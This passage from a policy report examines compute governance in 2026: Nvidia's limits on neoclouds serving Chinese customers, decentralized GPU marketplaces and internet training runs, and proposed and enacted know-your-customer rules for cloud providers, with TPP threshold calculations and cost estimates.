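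ServerNews also writes that the shortage pushed Chinese technology companies to rent more computing abroad. If so, Nvidia's checks on buyers partly shifted the problem from smuggled chips to rented ones, which made it more important who the neoclouds' own customers were.

### A limit on Chinese business

On November 3, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling cloud operators to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Five people cited by the newspaper said the condition applied only to new contracts. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) adds that Nvidia passed on the requirement verbally, through its sales force and regional teams. ServerNews says the requirement covered Nvidia's customers worldwide.

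Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that operators now had to track what share of their business was Chinese. But because the rule was only spoken, it may not be clear whether a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company counts as Chinese, or whether "services" means revenue or GPUs.

Whether an operator passes can depend on whether its Chinese business is measured by revenue or by number of GPUs. For example, an operator might have 1,000 B300s that rent for $7.19 an hour and 2,000 older GPUs that rent for $2. If it rents every B300 to a Chinese AI developer and all the older GPUs to European companies, Chinese business makes up 33% of its GPUs but 64% of its revenue.

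A percentage limit also doesn't cap the total computing power rented to Chinese customers. An operator with 100,000 GPUs could rent them 49,000, while one with 2,000 could rent them only 980. The limit would be hardest on a small neocloud built for a single Chinese tenant. ServerNews reported that one Singapore company said strict enforcement would certainly hurt its business because customers without links to China were hard to find.

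Chinese customers might make little difference to Oracle. The forecast that put ByteDance's cluster at 250,000 B300 equivalents also put Oracle's Abilene campus for OpenAI at more than 300,000. If Oracle had no other GPUs, ByteDance would account for about 45% of the total. Adding Tencent's reported 100,000 chips would raise the Chinese share to about 54%, assuming they were all B300s. Oracle's many other data centers and customers would lower that share.

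Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the 51% requirement to the news agency AFP, saying instead that American AI infrastructure had to succeed worldwide. The position seemed firmer two weeks later, when *Nvidia stellt Chip-Verkauf an Kunden mit viel Vermietung an China offenbar ein* (2026), a German market report, said that Nvidia would stop selling to customers that rented more than 50% of their GPUs to China. Later reports attribute that limit to Nvidia itself. The limit is based on the share of GPUs, so the operator in the example would pass.

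### No Chinese tenants at all

A week after the remote-access rule took effect, CNBC reported that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would get no GPUs if any of the computing power would go to Chinese companies. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, and Nvidia didn't immediately respond (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

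The reports differ slightly on what the sellers demanded. According to Stan, the sellers objected to neoclouds renting out the "resulting capacity," which suggests that a neocloud might keep Chinese tenants on machines it already has. The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes a ban on neoclouds that lease any computing to Chinese businesses. Under that version, a neocloud would have to give up its existing Chinese customers to get its next shipment.

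Sellers are stricter than Nvidia, which designed the chips, perhaps because they decided that a total ban was easier to check than a percentage. Verifying a 49% share requires reliable figures for every contract an operator has, while evidence of one Chinese tenant is enough to show a breach of a total ban. Sellers may also fear penalties under the new rule and not want to work out exactly which rentals remain legal. The government hadn't banned all rentals to Chinese companies, so one that wanted only a few GPUs could lose access that US law still allowed.

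Some sellers then had to find new buyers for chips meant for data centers with Chinese tenants. Thousands of B300s went up for resale, according to Stan, and Asian data centers began seeking American customers. The rental price of a B300 fell about 7% in a month.

In late November, The Information reported that Nvidia was requiring neoclouds to give it lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocated any chips. Faisal, who summarizes the report, says Nvidia can also take back an allocation if the neocloud's data center falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment.

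Faisal links the customer lists to export controls, and the lists would help Nvidia look for Chinese companies. But Nvidia may want them just as much for commercial reasons. When chips are scarce, a neocloud has an incentive to order more than it needs, and an AI startup may ask three neoclouds for the same 5,000 GPUs. By comparing the three lists, Nvidia could see that the startup needed only 5,000 GPUs, not 15,000. Taking chips back from a data center that is behind schedule also makes more sense as a way to avoid idle stock than as a national security measure.

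| Date in 2026 | Original outlet | Reported condition | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Financial Times | Buyers in Asia must be on a new approved list | No public comment |
| November 3 | Financial Times | At least 51% of services must go to non-Chinese companies | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| By November 17 | Several outlets, citing Nvidia | No more than 50% of a customer's GPUs may go to Chinese companies | Reports attribute the limit to Nvidia |
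| November 26 | CNBC | Sellers refuse chips if any capacity goes to Chinese companies | No immediate response |
| Late November | The Information | Neoclouds must provide customer lists before allocation | Declined to comment |

Nvidia has been more open about its own organization. On November 17 it announced a standing board committee on national security and export controls. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that Nvidia's trade compliance teams will answer directly to this committee. That should make it harder for a sales manager to overrule them, but it doesn't clarify what a neocloud has to prove.

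### Bitdeer blocks addresses

Bitdeer, a Singapore-based company that started in Bitcoin mining and now also rents out GPUs, announced its own restrictions in early December. It blocked connections to its GPU and "Token" services from IP addresses in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026) reports that Bitdeer also strengthened its know-your-customer reviews for all customers, regardless of country.

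The address block has the usual weaknesses of country blocking. An engineer in Shanghai can get around it with a VPN, while a German engineer visiting Beijing could lose access even if their employer has no Chinese owner.

The wider customer reviews could be far more useful, because they could reveal that a Singapore subsidiary has a Chinese parent. That depends on whether Bitdeer asks for evidence of ownership or accepts a signed statement, and EconoTimes doesn't describe the procedure.

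### Nvidia as a private regulator

Nvidia can influence companies that no American regulator supervises, because they need chips. A neocloud in Malaysia, for example, may have no office in the United States and no domestic law requiring it to identify its customers. The US government used the same kind of leverage when it made G42 give up Chinese equipment, but Nvidia can apply it to many more companies and act quickly. Its sales staff were passing on the 51% condition about two weeks before BIS announced the remote-access rule.

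Nvidia's leverage is greatest over a neocloud that wants more chips and has nowhere else to get them. A neocloud that plans no further purchases can ignore Nvidia's wishes, at least until it needs repairs or support. One that does want more chips can buy from the owners now reselling B300s, who may not ask for a customer list. If GPU prices keep falling, sellers may become less selective. The Next Web expects some of the buyers Nvidia has excluded to turn to Chinese chipmakers, which would put them beyond Nvidia's influence.

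A customer list is also weaker evidence than a visit. The neocloud writes the list before the chips arrive, and its tenants can change a month later. A tenant may be a shell company or a platform with thousands of users of its own. Nvidia could ask for regular updates and inspect a sample of data centers, as it reportedly did for the white list, but someone would have to pay for the inspections as long as the chips remained in use.

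Nvidia has a conflict of interest because it loses sales whenever it refuses a buyer. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new US rules could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, and critics' claim that up to 20% of Nvidia's revenue comes from demand linked to China. A 50% limit would have let Nvidia keep many of those sales while showing Washington that it was doing something. But removing more than half of its Asian buyers was costly, and a company interested only in short-term sales probably wouldn't have done it without outside pressure.

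The policy could also change with Nvidia's leadership. Jensen Huang, who had argued for years against giving up the Chinese market, resigned as chief executive in November. The company's chair said the board didn't intend to bring him back, but he returned later that month. Nvidia created its export-control committee while he was away. BIS can also change its rules, as it did when it suspended the affiliates rule, but it has to publish the change.

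Neoclouds have their own reasons to worry about giving Nvidia their customer lists. Nvidia is their main supplier, and has also invested in some of them and rents computing from some. In September 2025 it agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Faisal reports that Nvidia has disclosed potential purchase commitments to neoclouds of up to $32 billion, which depend partly on its approval. A list of who rents from each neocloud, and how much computing they need, could help Nvidia sell directly to those customers and decide which neoclouds to support. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has misused the lists, but a neocloud that suspected misuse would find it hard to refuse the next request.

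The lack of published criteria also hurts honest companies. The Next Web describes a Malaysian or Singaporean operator that could lose its place because of a shareholder it can't easily explain. The operator can reapply after making changes, but it may have to guess which changes Nvidia wants. If BIS published a rule, the operator could at least read the definition of a restricted owner, ask a lawyer whether the definition covers its shareholder, and perhaps challenge a decision.

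Nvidia could fix part of this without revealing how it catches smugglers. It could publish how it defines a Chinese company, how it measures the 50% share and how long a second review should take. An outside auditor could hold the customer lists and tell Nvidia only whether a neocloud had passed, so Nvidia's sales staff would never see the names. Nvidia would then lose the commercial information in the lists, which might make it less willing to agree.

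## Peer-to-peer and decentralized GPU marketplaces

Peer-to-peer marketplaces usually call people who rent out their idle GPUs hosts. A neocloud may have to give Nvidia a list of its customers to get Nvidia's next chips, but hosts are under no such pressure.

Companies run some of these marketplaces. Vast.ai lists machines that belong to individuals and data centers, and Salad pays the owners of gaming PCs to run its customers' jobs. The renter has an account with the company, which can reject an order or close the account.

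Others, such as Akash, io.net and Nosana, use a protocol, a set of published rules that software carries out. They record payments on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A renter pays from a wallet, a pair of cryptographic keys that controls money on the ledger. Each host can decline a job, but perhaps nobody can bar a renter from the whole market.

Marketplaces often mix the two models. io.net settles payments on a blockchain, but a company runs its website and customer area. In 2024 the company's staff blocked large numbers of machines from joining, so it could probably block renters too.

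### Two rentals

To rent from Vast.ai, a customer opens an account, adds a payment method and picks a machine from a list that shows the chip, memory and hourly price. Vast.ai then starts the customer's program on the host's machine in a container, a package that holds the program and everything it needs to run. In an old thread titled *Vast.ai* on the fast.ai programming forum, the company described itself as a Delaware corporation that used Stripe to process card payments. Its *Data Processing Agreement* is between the customer and Vast.ai Inc., so an investigator would at least know which company to contact.

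On Akash, a renter creates a wallet without giving a name and puts cryptocurrency in it. The renter then publishes a description of the machine it needs, and accepts one of the bids that hosts submit. The protocol holds a deposit and pays the host from it while the job runs. The host can see the wallet's address, the container and its network traffic. If the renter bought the cryptocurrency on an exchange, the exchange may have checked the renter's identity, but it doesn't pass that information to the host.

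### What renters and hosts have to show

MicroDC, a little-known marketplace, has unusually strict published rules. Both renters and hosts must confirm an email address and phone number, upload a government ID and pass a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. MicroDC also bars accounts from countries under US sanctions or EU or UN embargoes. An ordinary AWS customer outside India faces fewer identity checks.

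Other companies rely more on users' promises. RunPod, which rents out GPUs by the hour, makes users declare that they aren't on a US sanctions list or acting for the Venezuelan government, according to ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*. They must also declare that they aren't in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or three Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine. China isn't one of the named places, so a Chinese company that isn't on a US sanctions list could truthfully agree.

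SF Compute offers its marketplace only as US export-control and sanctions law permits, and customers pay before the delivery date. TensorDock treats each order as an offer that it can accept or decline, and it has separate terms for hosts.

Marketplaces have a financial reason to check hosts' equipment more closely than renters' identities, because a host can collect money for a GPU that doesn't exist, while prepayment covers most of the financial risk from renters.

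### The fake GPUs on io.net

In April 2024, GPU suppliers hoped to receive some of a new cryptocurrency that io.net was expected to give away. Chief executive Ahmad Shadid then reported "an enormous spike of ~1.8M fake GPUs" trying to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock of AI chips more than a year and a half later at the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100s.

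Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that the attackers used virtualized GPUs, which are software imitations or slices of real ones. They also used leaked user IDs to make nonexistent machines appear on io.net's public status page. CryptoRank adds that the machines looked normal at first because they sent valid "heartbeats," the regular messages that show a machine is online. Any computer can send these messages, so they are weak evidence that a machine has a GPU.

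io.net now tests hosts' machines every hour. Its documentation, *Proof of Work*, tells hosts to expect the test to take up to 15 minutes, or as much as a quarter of each hour. Tests of this kind generally give the GPU a calculation that a weaker or imaginary one couldn't finish in time. After the attack, io.net's dashboard also began to count verified machines separately from connected ones. The test can't establish who owns a GPU or whether the owner copies renters' data.

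### Size and price

Episodes like this show why it matters whether a marketplace's headline number counts GPUs that are connected, verified or rented. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells blockchain services, says that the Gensyn protocol reported the equivalent of more than 5,000 H100s on its launch day in April 2026. Even if all of that capacity was real and available, it would equal about 1% of the computing power in the cluster that Oracle is estimated to rent to ByteDance.

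The chips range from gaming cards to the data-center GPUs that neoclouds rent out. A listing is typically one machine with up to eight GPUs. Some marketplaces also offer clusters, but machines in different buildings usually have only an ordinary internet connection between them.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* gives mid-2026 prices of $1.25 an hour for an A100, an older Nvidia chip, and about $50 an hour for a server with eight B200s. Sixteen A100s cost $20 an hour, which Cruz presents as a much lower cost of taking part. But the B200 server is about 3.6 times as fast as the sixteen A100s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the A100s cost about 44% more for the same amount of peak computing, despite the lower hourly price.

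### What fits on a few machines

Running a trained model mostly requires enough memory to hold its weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it fits on two 80-gigabyte A100s, which cost $2.50 an hour at Cruz's price. The same model fits on one A100 if its weights are compressed to 4 bits each.

Researchers are also learning to adapt existing models on computers connected over the internet. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a method for doing this with open models on consumer GPUs in different places. Compressing what the machines send each other let the method process data more than 40 times as fast as an uncompressed version, with results at least as good.

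Training a frontier model from scratch is much harder to distribute because the GPUs exchange so much data. Data-center links carry hundreds of gigabits a second, and ordinary internet links carry hundreds of megabits, about a thousandth as much. With the simplest method, each exchange takes:

time = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ upload speed

Epoch AI applies this to DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. One exchange at 32 bits per parameter would take about eight days over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. Training needed about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take 5,000 years.

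### The record so far

Developers have found two main ways around this. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) gave each participant a full copy of the model. Participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates compressed more than 146-fold, which took 70 seconds on average. But each participant needed at least eight B200s to hold the model.

The other way is to split the model so that each machine holds only a few layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method to train Pluralis-8B over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. No participant had the complete weights. The machines have to communicate far more often, and the run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster.

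The estimates for the first three runs below are based on roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The fourth run, Marin, is an open research model trained in the ordinary way, on 11 racks of linked Nvidia GPUs. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives the model's size and completion date, and *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (Huxiu, 2026) gives the hardware and planned amount of computing.

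| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B, mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in five US data centers | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 participants at a time, with at least eight B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ |
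| Marin, November 2026 | 535 billion, 23 billion active per token | 18 trillion | 792 linked GPUs | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |

Covenant-72B appears to have used the most computing of any internet training run. Orion-100B, which Cruz calls the largest such run, is the largest only by model size. It stopped after about two days because of cost, and at the same speed it would have taken about five and a half years to process as many tokens as Covenant-72B did.

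Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, slightly above the 65.6 scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

The Covenant-72B training run used about 1/200 of the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That is in the same range as the largest training runs conducted over the internet, which Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 had used about a thousandth of the computing behind Grok 4, a leading model from that year. If ByteDance's cluster in Southeast Asia is as large as forecast, it could do as much computing as the Covenant-72B run in about 36 minutes.

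### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI found that the computing power used for training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because organizers would have to attract an enormous number of chips. It estimates that the largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

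The lower figure is based on Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, the project had enough computing power for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The upper figure assumes that AI could attract as much hardware spending as Bitcoin mining, about $30 billion, which would be enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. The range is wide because volunteers and paid miners have very different reasons to join.

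Growth in 2026 seems to have fallen behind the trend. Twenty-fold growth from even the smallest of the leading runs that Epoch AI counted would have produced a run of more than 10²⁴ operations by now, but nobody appears to have announced one. In April, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted the run, and called its decentralization "theatre," according to BlockEden.xyz. The remaining participants planned a trillion-parameter run for May, but no finished model of that size seems to have followed. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a later model from the same part of the network, has 10 billion parameters.

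Technical problems also remain. Many large models, including Marin, use only a few of their many "experts," or specialized parts, for each token. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), whose experiments go up to only one billion parameters, warns that spreading experts across distant sites can increase traffic and make training unstable. Epoch AI is more optimistic about bandwidth but calculates that a run with 10,000 participants might need six times as much computing to reach the same quality.

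Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and getting scores, is easier to distribute because separate machines can generate the attempts without constant contact. Epoch AI describes a 2025 project, INTELLECT-2, that used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. If developers do more of their training with reinforcement learning, slow connections between machines will matter less.

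### Open access and missing names

Defenders of these marketplaces point to price and access. The old fast.ai thread advertised training at a third to a fifth of the usual cost. Like platforms, the marketplaces are open to people whom the large clouds have refused a GPU quota. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) argues that independent contributors are catching up with the United States and China faster than either country is catching up with the other, but the figures for 2026 don't support that.

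A renter on a peer-to-peer marketplace may not have to give the host a name, but the host controls the machine and could usually read whatever the renter puts on it. A large cloud provider knows more about who the customer is but has usually agreed not to look at the customer's data.

Regulators worry about losing a point of control. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large data centers are attractive to regulate because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet limits which models data center rules can reach. The title of Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* still seems about right for frontier models, but the concern is already justified for small-scale misuse, which needs only one server.

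These systems still have some records and some people in charge. A blockchain keeps a permanent public list of payments, though without names. Pluralis ran a service that admitted each machine to its training run and verified the machine's software. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare, which could have closed the accounts. Few homes have a server with eight B200s, so many participants probably rented theirs from a cloud or data center that had its own customer records, although BlockEden.xyz describes them as anonymous people on home internet connections.

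Hosts also have legal duties. An American who rents out a gaming PC is strictly liable for violating US sanctions, just as Amazon and Microsoft are. Those companies have customers' names to screen, but a host on a protocol may have only a wallet address. The host could check it against the cryptocurrency addresses on OFAC's SDN List, but a new wallet won't be listed.

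## Existing checks compared with proposed AI know-your-customer duties

A host on a GPU marketplace may know a renter only by a wallet address, and a large cloud provider may have little more than a customer's name, phone number and working payment card. Since 2023, researchers and the US government have proposed four main schemes that would require more information. They differ mostly in which customers they cover and how much computing triggers a check.

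### Four versions of the duty

Egan and Heim wanted to check only the largest users. Under their 2023 scheme, the government would set a threshold in total operations and revise it as training methods improved. The threshold would be high enough to leave out developers who aren't working on frontier AI. Providers would gather information about customers above it, look for fraud and keep records. They would also report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile supplied by the government, and the government could order providers to refuse service. Egan and Heim suggested barring Entity List companies from renting above the threshold, but opposed a ban on all Chinese customers. They thought a ban would cost American cloud providers business and push China to build its own capacity or rent elsewhere.

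The US government's first detailed proposal covered far more people. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, through a written customer identification program (CIP), and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if they knew that a foreign customer's order could allow the customer to train a large AI model useful for hacking. The department could also have ordered providers to block or restrict accounts linked to a particular country or person.

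A provider could have avoided the CIP by showing the Commerce Department that it was good at stopping abuse. After receiving a description of the provider's abuse deterrence program (ADP), the Commerce Secretary could have exempted the provider, one type of account or one foreign reseller. The exemption would have covered identity checks but not reports on AI training.

Comments on the proposed rule closed in April 2024, and the Commerce Department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. The training reports and the reseller duty were based on the 2023 executive order, which the government has revoked. The identity checks were based on a separate order from January 2021, so they would be easier to revive.

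The third scheme puts the duty on the company that buys the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. To qualify, the exporter must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent is located, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

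A Chinese cloud company could therefore end up screening its customers to satisfy an American regulator. BIS promised to check the certifications routinely, but it has much less access to data centers in China than to those in the United States. BIS expected the policy to add only about 100 license applications a year.

The fourth scheme, the remote-access rule of November 2026, is the only one that gives data center operators a general legal duty to check their customers.

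### What the remote-access rule makes operators find out

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews applications case by case. A data center operator that later takes on such a customer also needs a license, even if, as Morrison Foerster points out, it had no part in the original sale.

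In practice, an operator has to work through several questions:

1. Where are the headquarters of the customer and its ultimate parent?
2. Does anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country own or control any part of the customer, directly or through other companies?
3. Do these customers have access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), either in this data center or across linked ones?
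4. Are they using the chips for a commercial recommender system, which the rule exempts?
5. If the computing is above the threshold and no exemption applies, has BIS granted a license?

The second question is broader than the test for a license. If a company in Shanghai owns 10% of a German startup, the operator should find the stake through due diligence, even though the startup's headquarters and ultimate parent are outside China. BIS refers to "any" ownership, while the 2024 proposal covered owners with at least 25% and the Treasury's sanctions rule starts at 50%. An operator that relies on a form designed for either threshold could miss the 10% stake.

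The headquarters test also leaves room for evasion. If a person in Shanghai owns a Singapore company directly, the company has no Chinese parent. The operator would learn about the owner but might not need a license, unless it concluded that the Singapore office was a front and the company's real headquarters were in Shanghai.

Recommender systems choose which videos or products to show people, and BIS exempted them because it thinks they don't pose the same security threat. The exemption could matter a lot to ByteDance, which runs TikTok. But it makes the legality of a rental depend on what the customer does with the chips, which is what a cloud provider is least able to check. A power meter may distinguish training from inference without distinguishing a recommender from a language model. The provider would probably have to rely on the customer's word, perhaps with a right to audit.

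Data centers that already provided this much computing to covered customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions," a threat to withhold their next chips, much as Nvidia and its sellers have done. Applying is also risky because the operator must tell BIS about its past rentals. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments could be challenged.

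The rule applies when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, and BIS says it is aimed at overseas data centers. A US data center that buys its chips domestically normally needs no export license for them, so a Chinese company can probably still rent GPUs in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer.

Operators may have trouble getting quick answers about what the rule means. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027.

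### How many chips make 12 million TPP?

TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip's TPP is the highest result across the number formats it supports. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The H200 has the same processor with more memory, so its TPP is the same. A B300 reaches about 36,000 in 16-bit arithmetic but 54,000 in 4-bit arithmetic, because it performs six times as many 4-bit operations a second.

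| Chip | Approximate TPP | GPUs needed to reach 12 million | Servers with eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 16,000 | 750 | 94 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 28 |

These estimates are based on the chips' published speeds. They fit BIS's January 2026 rule, which places the H200 below 21,000. Even with chips just under that limit, it would take about 571 GPUs to reach the threshold.

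The measure is stricter for customers that use new chips. Developers still do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, where 222 B300s are only about as fast as 500 H100s. A customer that replaces its H100s with B300s can therefore do about a third less training before it reaches the threshold.

INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell GPUs in Jakarta have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of at least 83 million, seven times the threshold. If INF Tech still uses them, Indosat will need a license to continue the service, unless the work falls under the recommender exemption. Shenzhen University's $28,000 could have rented one H200 server for a month, and that server's TPP is about 1% of the threshold.

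TPP measures computing power at one moment, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold counts total operations over time. At 40% utilization, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold. The remote-access rule therefore reaches customers far too small to train a frontier model, though such customers could run or adapt one for many users. Because the rule's limit does not depend on duration, a customer using 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, but one using 700 for a year does not.

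BIS's wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether to add different customers' computing together. Suppose a data center in Malaysia rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another. The first uses 8 million TPP and the second 4.8 million. Neither amount requires a license on its own, but the combined 12.8 million could. BIS refers in one place to computing provided to "companies" and in another to "an entity." Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the rest, which suggests that the firm expects BIS to add these customers together.

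Operators also have to count linked data centers together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. This stops an operator from dividing a cluster between two buildings on paper, but a customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, none of which can see the other four contracts. Splitting the rental this way would suit a customer running copies of a finished model better than one training a large model.

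Checks on cloud customers do not affect chips that Chinese companies already hold. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

### Current practice beside the four schemes

In the table, "required" means a law imposes the check or the scheme would. "Commercial" means providers do it to get paid or to run the service. "Contract" means a supplier, another provider or a government demands it in return for something, such as chips or an export license. "Voluntary" means the check is a provider's own choice, and "absent" means providers don't routinely do it. "Implied" means a scheme would be hard to carry out without the check.

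The first three columns describe usual US practice without the remote-access rule.

| Check | Hyperscalers | Neoclouds | Marketplaces | Egan and Heim, 2023 | Commerce proposal, 2024 | Chip license condition, January 2026 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect identity | Commercial | Commercial | Commercial, or absent on protocols | Required | Required for foreign customers | Contract | Required |
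| Verify it | Commercial, mainly payment | Commercial, mainly payment | Voluntary at a few, otherwise absent | Required | Required | Contract | Implied |
| Find beneficial owners | Commercial, for large contracts | Contract, for Chinese links | Absent | Implied | Required | Contract, for ultimate parents | Required |
| Identify end users | Mostly absent | Mostly absent | Absent | Implied | Required for subtenants | Contract, for listed countries | Implied |
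| Cover resellers | Contract | Mostly absent | Absent | Implied | Required if foreign | Implied | Implied |
| Keep records | Commercial | Commercial | Commercial | Required | Required | Required of exporters | Required |
| Measure compute | Commercial | Commercial | Commercial | Required | Implied | Implied | Required |
| Detect large training runs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required | Implied | Absent | Absent |
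| Report to government | Absent, except on legal demand | Absent, except on legal demand | Absent, except on legal demand | Required for high-risk customers | Required for some training runs | Contract | Required in license applications |
| Refuse service | Required for sanctions, otherwise voluntary | Required for sanctions, contract for Chinese tenants | Required for sanctions | Required on government order | Required on government order | Contract | Required without a license |

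Providers already meter usage for billing, so a government could adopt a compute threshold without requiring them to build much new equipment. Identifying a customer's owners and end users is harder, because a provider can get paid without knowing who they are, and its existing systems may have no place to record this information.

The same gap weakens enforcement, since a duty to refuse Chinese-owned companies has little effect on a provider that never asks who owns its customers.

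### Do providers already do enough?

Microsoft and Google Cloud told the Commerce Department in 2024 that their existing measures met the government's aims. CCIA also preferred abuse deterrence to mandatory identity checks, as did NSTAC, whose study an Amazon executive co-led. Whether they are right depends on which of the government's aims is being considered.

The case for relying on abuse teams instead of identity checks is strongest for stopping attacks, because these teams can catch hackers who would get past an identity check with a stolen name or account. An exemption for providers that do this well seems sensible, at least for hyperscalers. A small hosting company might not be able to afford the same tools and might have to run identity checks instead, even if it had few foreign customers.

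The Commerce Department also wanted to identify attackers after an attack. In its 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that foreign hackers quickly replace the servers they lose, and that investigators can't get a name from a foreign reseller that never recorded one. Existing checks do much less to identify customers. Respondents to a 2021 consultation reported that providers collected no uniform set of data and normally required only an email address and a payment method.

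The industry's arguments about large training runs conflict. Existing practice could meet the aim of reporting these runs only if providers can recognize them, which would weaken the objection from CCIA and other associations that providers lack information about customers' AI training.

Microsoft had earlier been more favorable to customer checks for AI. Egan and Heim cite it as one of the first to suggest a know-your-customer scheme for AI computing, and its president, Brad Smith, called in 2023 for techniques based on the idea. This is consistent with opposing the 2024 proposal, since a company can support checks on a few frontier developers but object to verifying every foreigner who rents a web server.

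The industry hasn't always agreed either. The 2021 consultation drew only 21 comments, and respondents generally supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers. Some opposed any exemptions, which they thought would defeat the purpose.

Existing practice is least adequate for enforcing export controls. Abuse monitoring can't reveal who owns a customer, and until November 2026 a provider usually had no legal reason to find out whether a customer's parent company was in Shanghai.

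### What a check would cost

The Commerce Department estimated that an identity check would cost $39, assuming 20 minutes of work. In reply, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited bank reviews that cost $500 to $4,500 each, but those involve much more work. At the department's implied rate of $117 an hour, $500 would pay for a little over four hours and $4,500 for about a working week.

| Cost of each check | One million accounts | 1,000 large customers |
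|---|---|---|
| $39 | $39 million | $39,000 |
| $500 | $500 million | $500,000 |
| $4,500 | $4.5 billion | $4.5 million |

Even by the Commerce Department's estimate, checking a million accounts once a year would take 333,000 hours, the work of about 167 full-time employees. The checks would also discourage some small customers. Someone who spends $20 a month on a web server brings in $240 a year, and a $39 check would cost about a sixth of that. A $4,500 review would cost almost 19 times what the customer pays in a year, so the coalition is right that a bank's review would make no sense for such an account.

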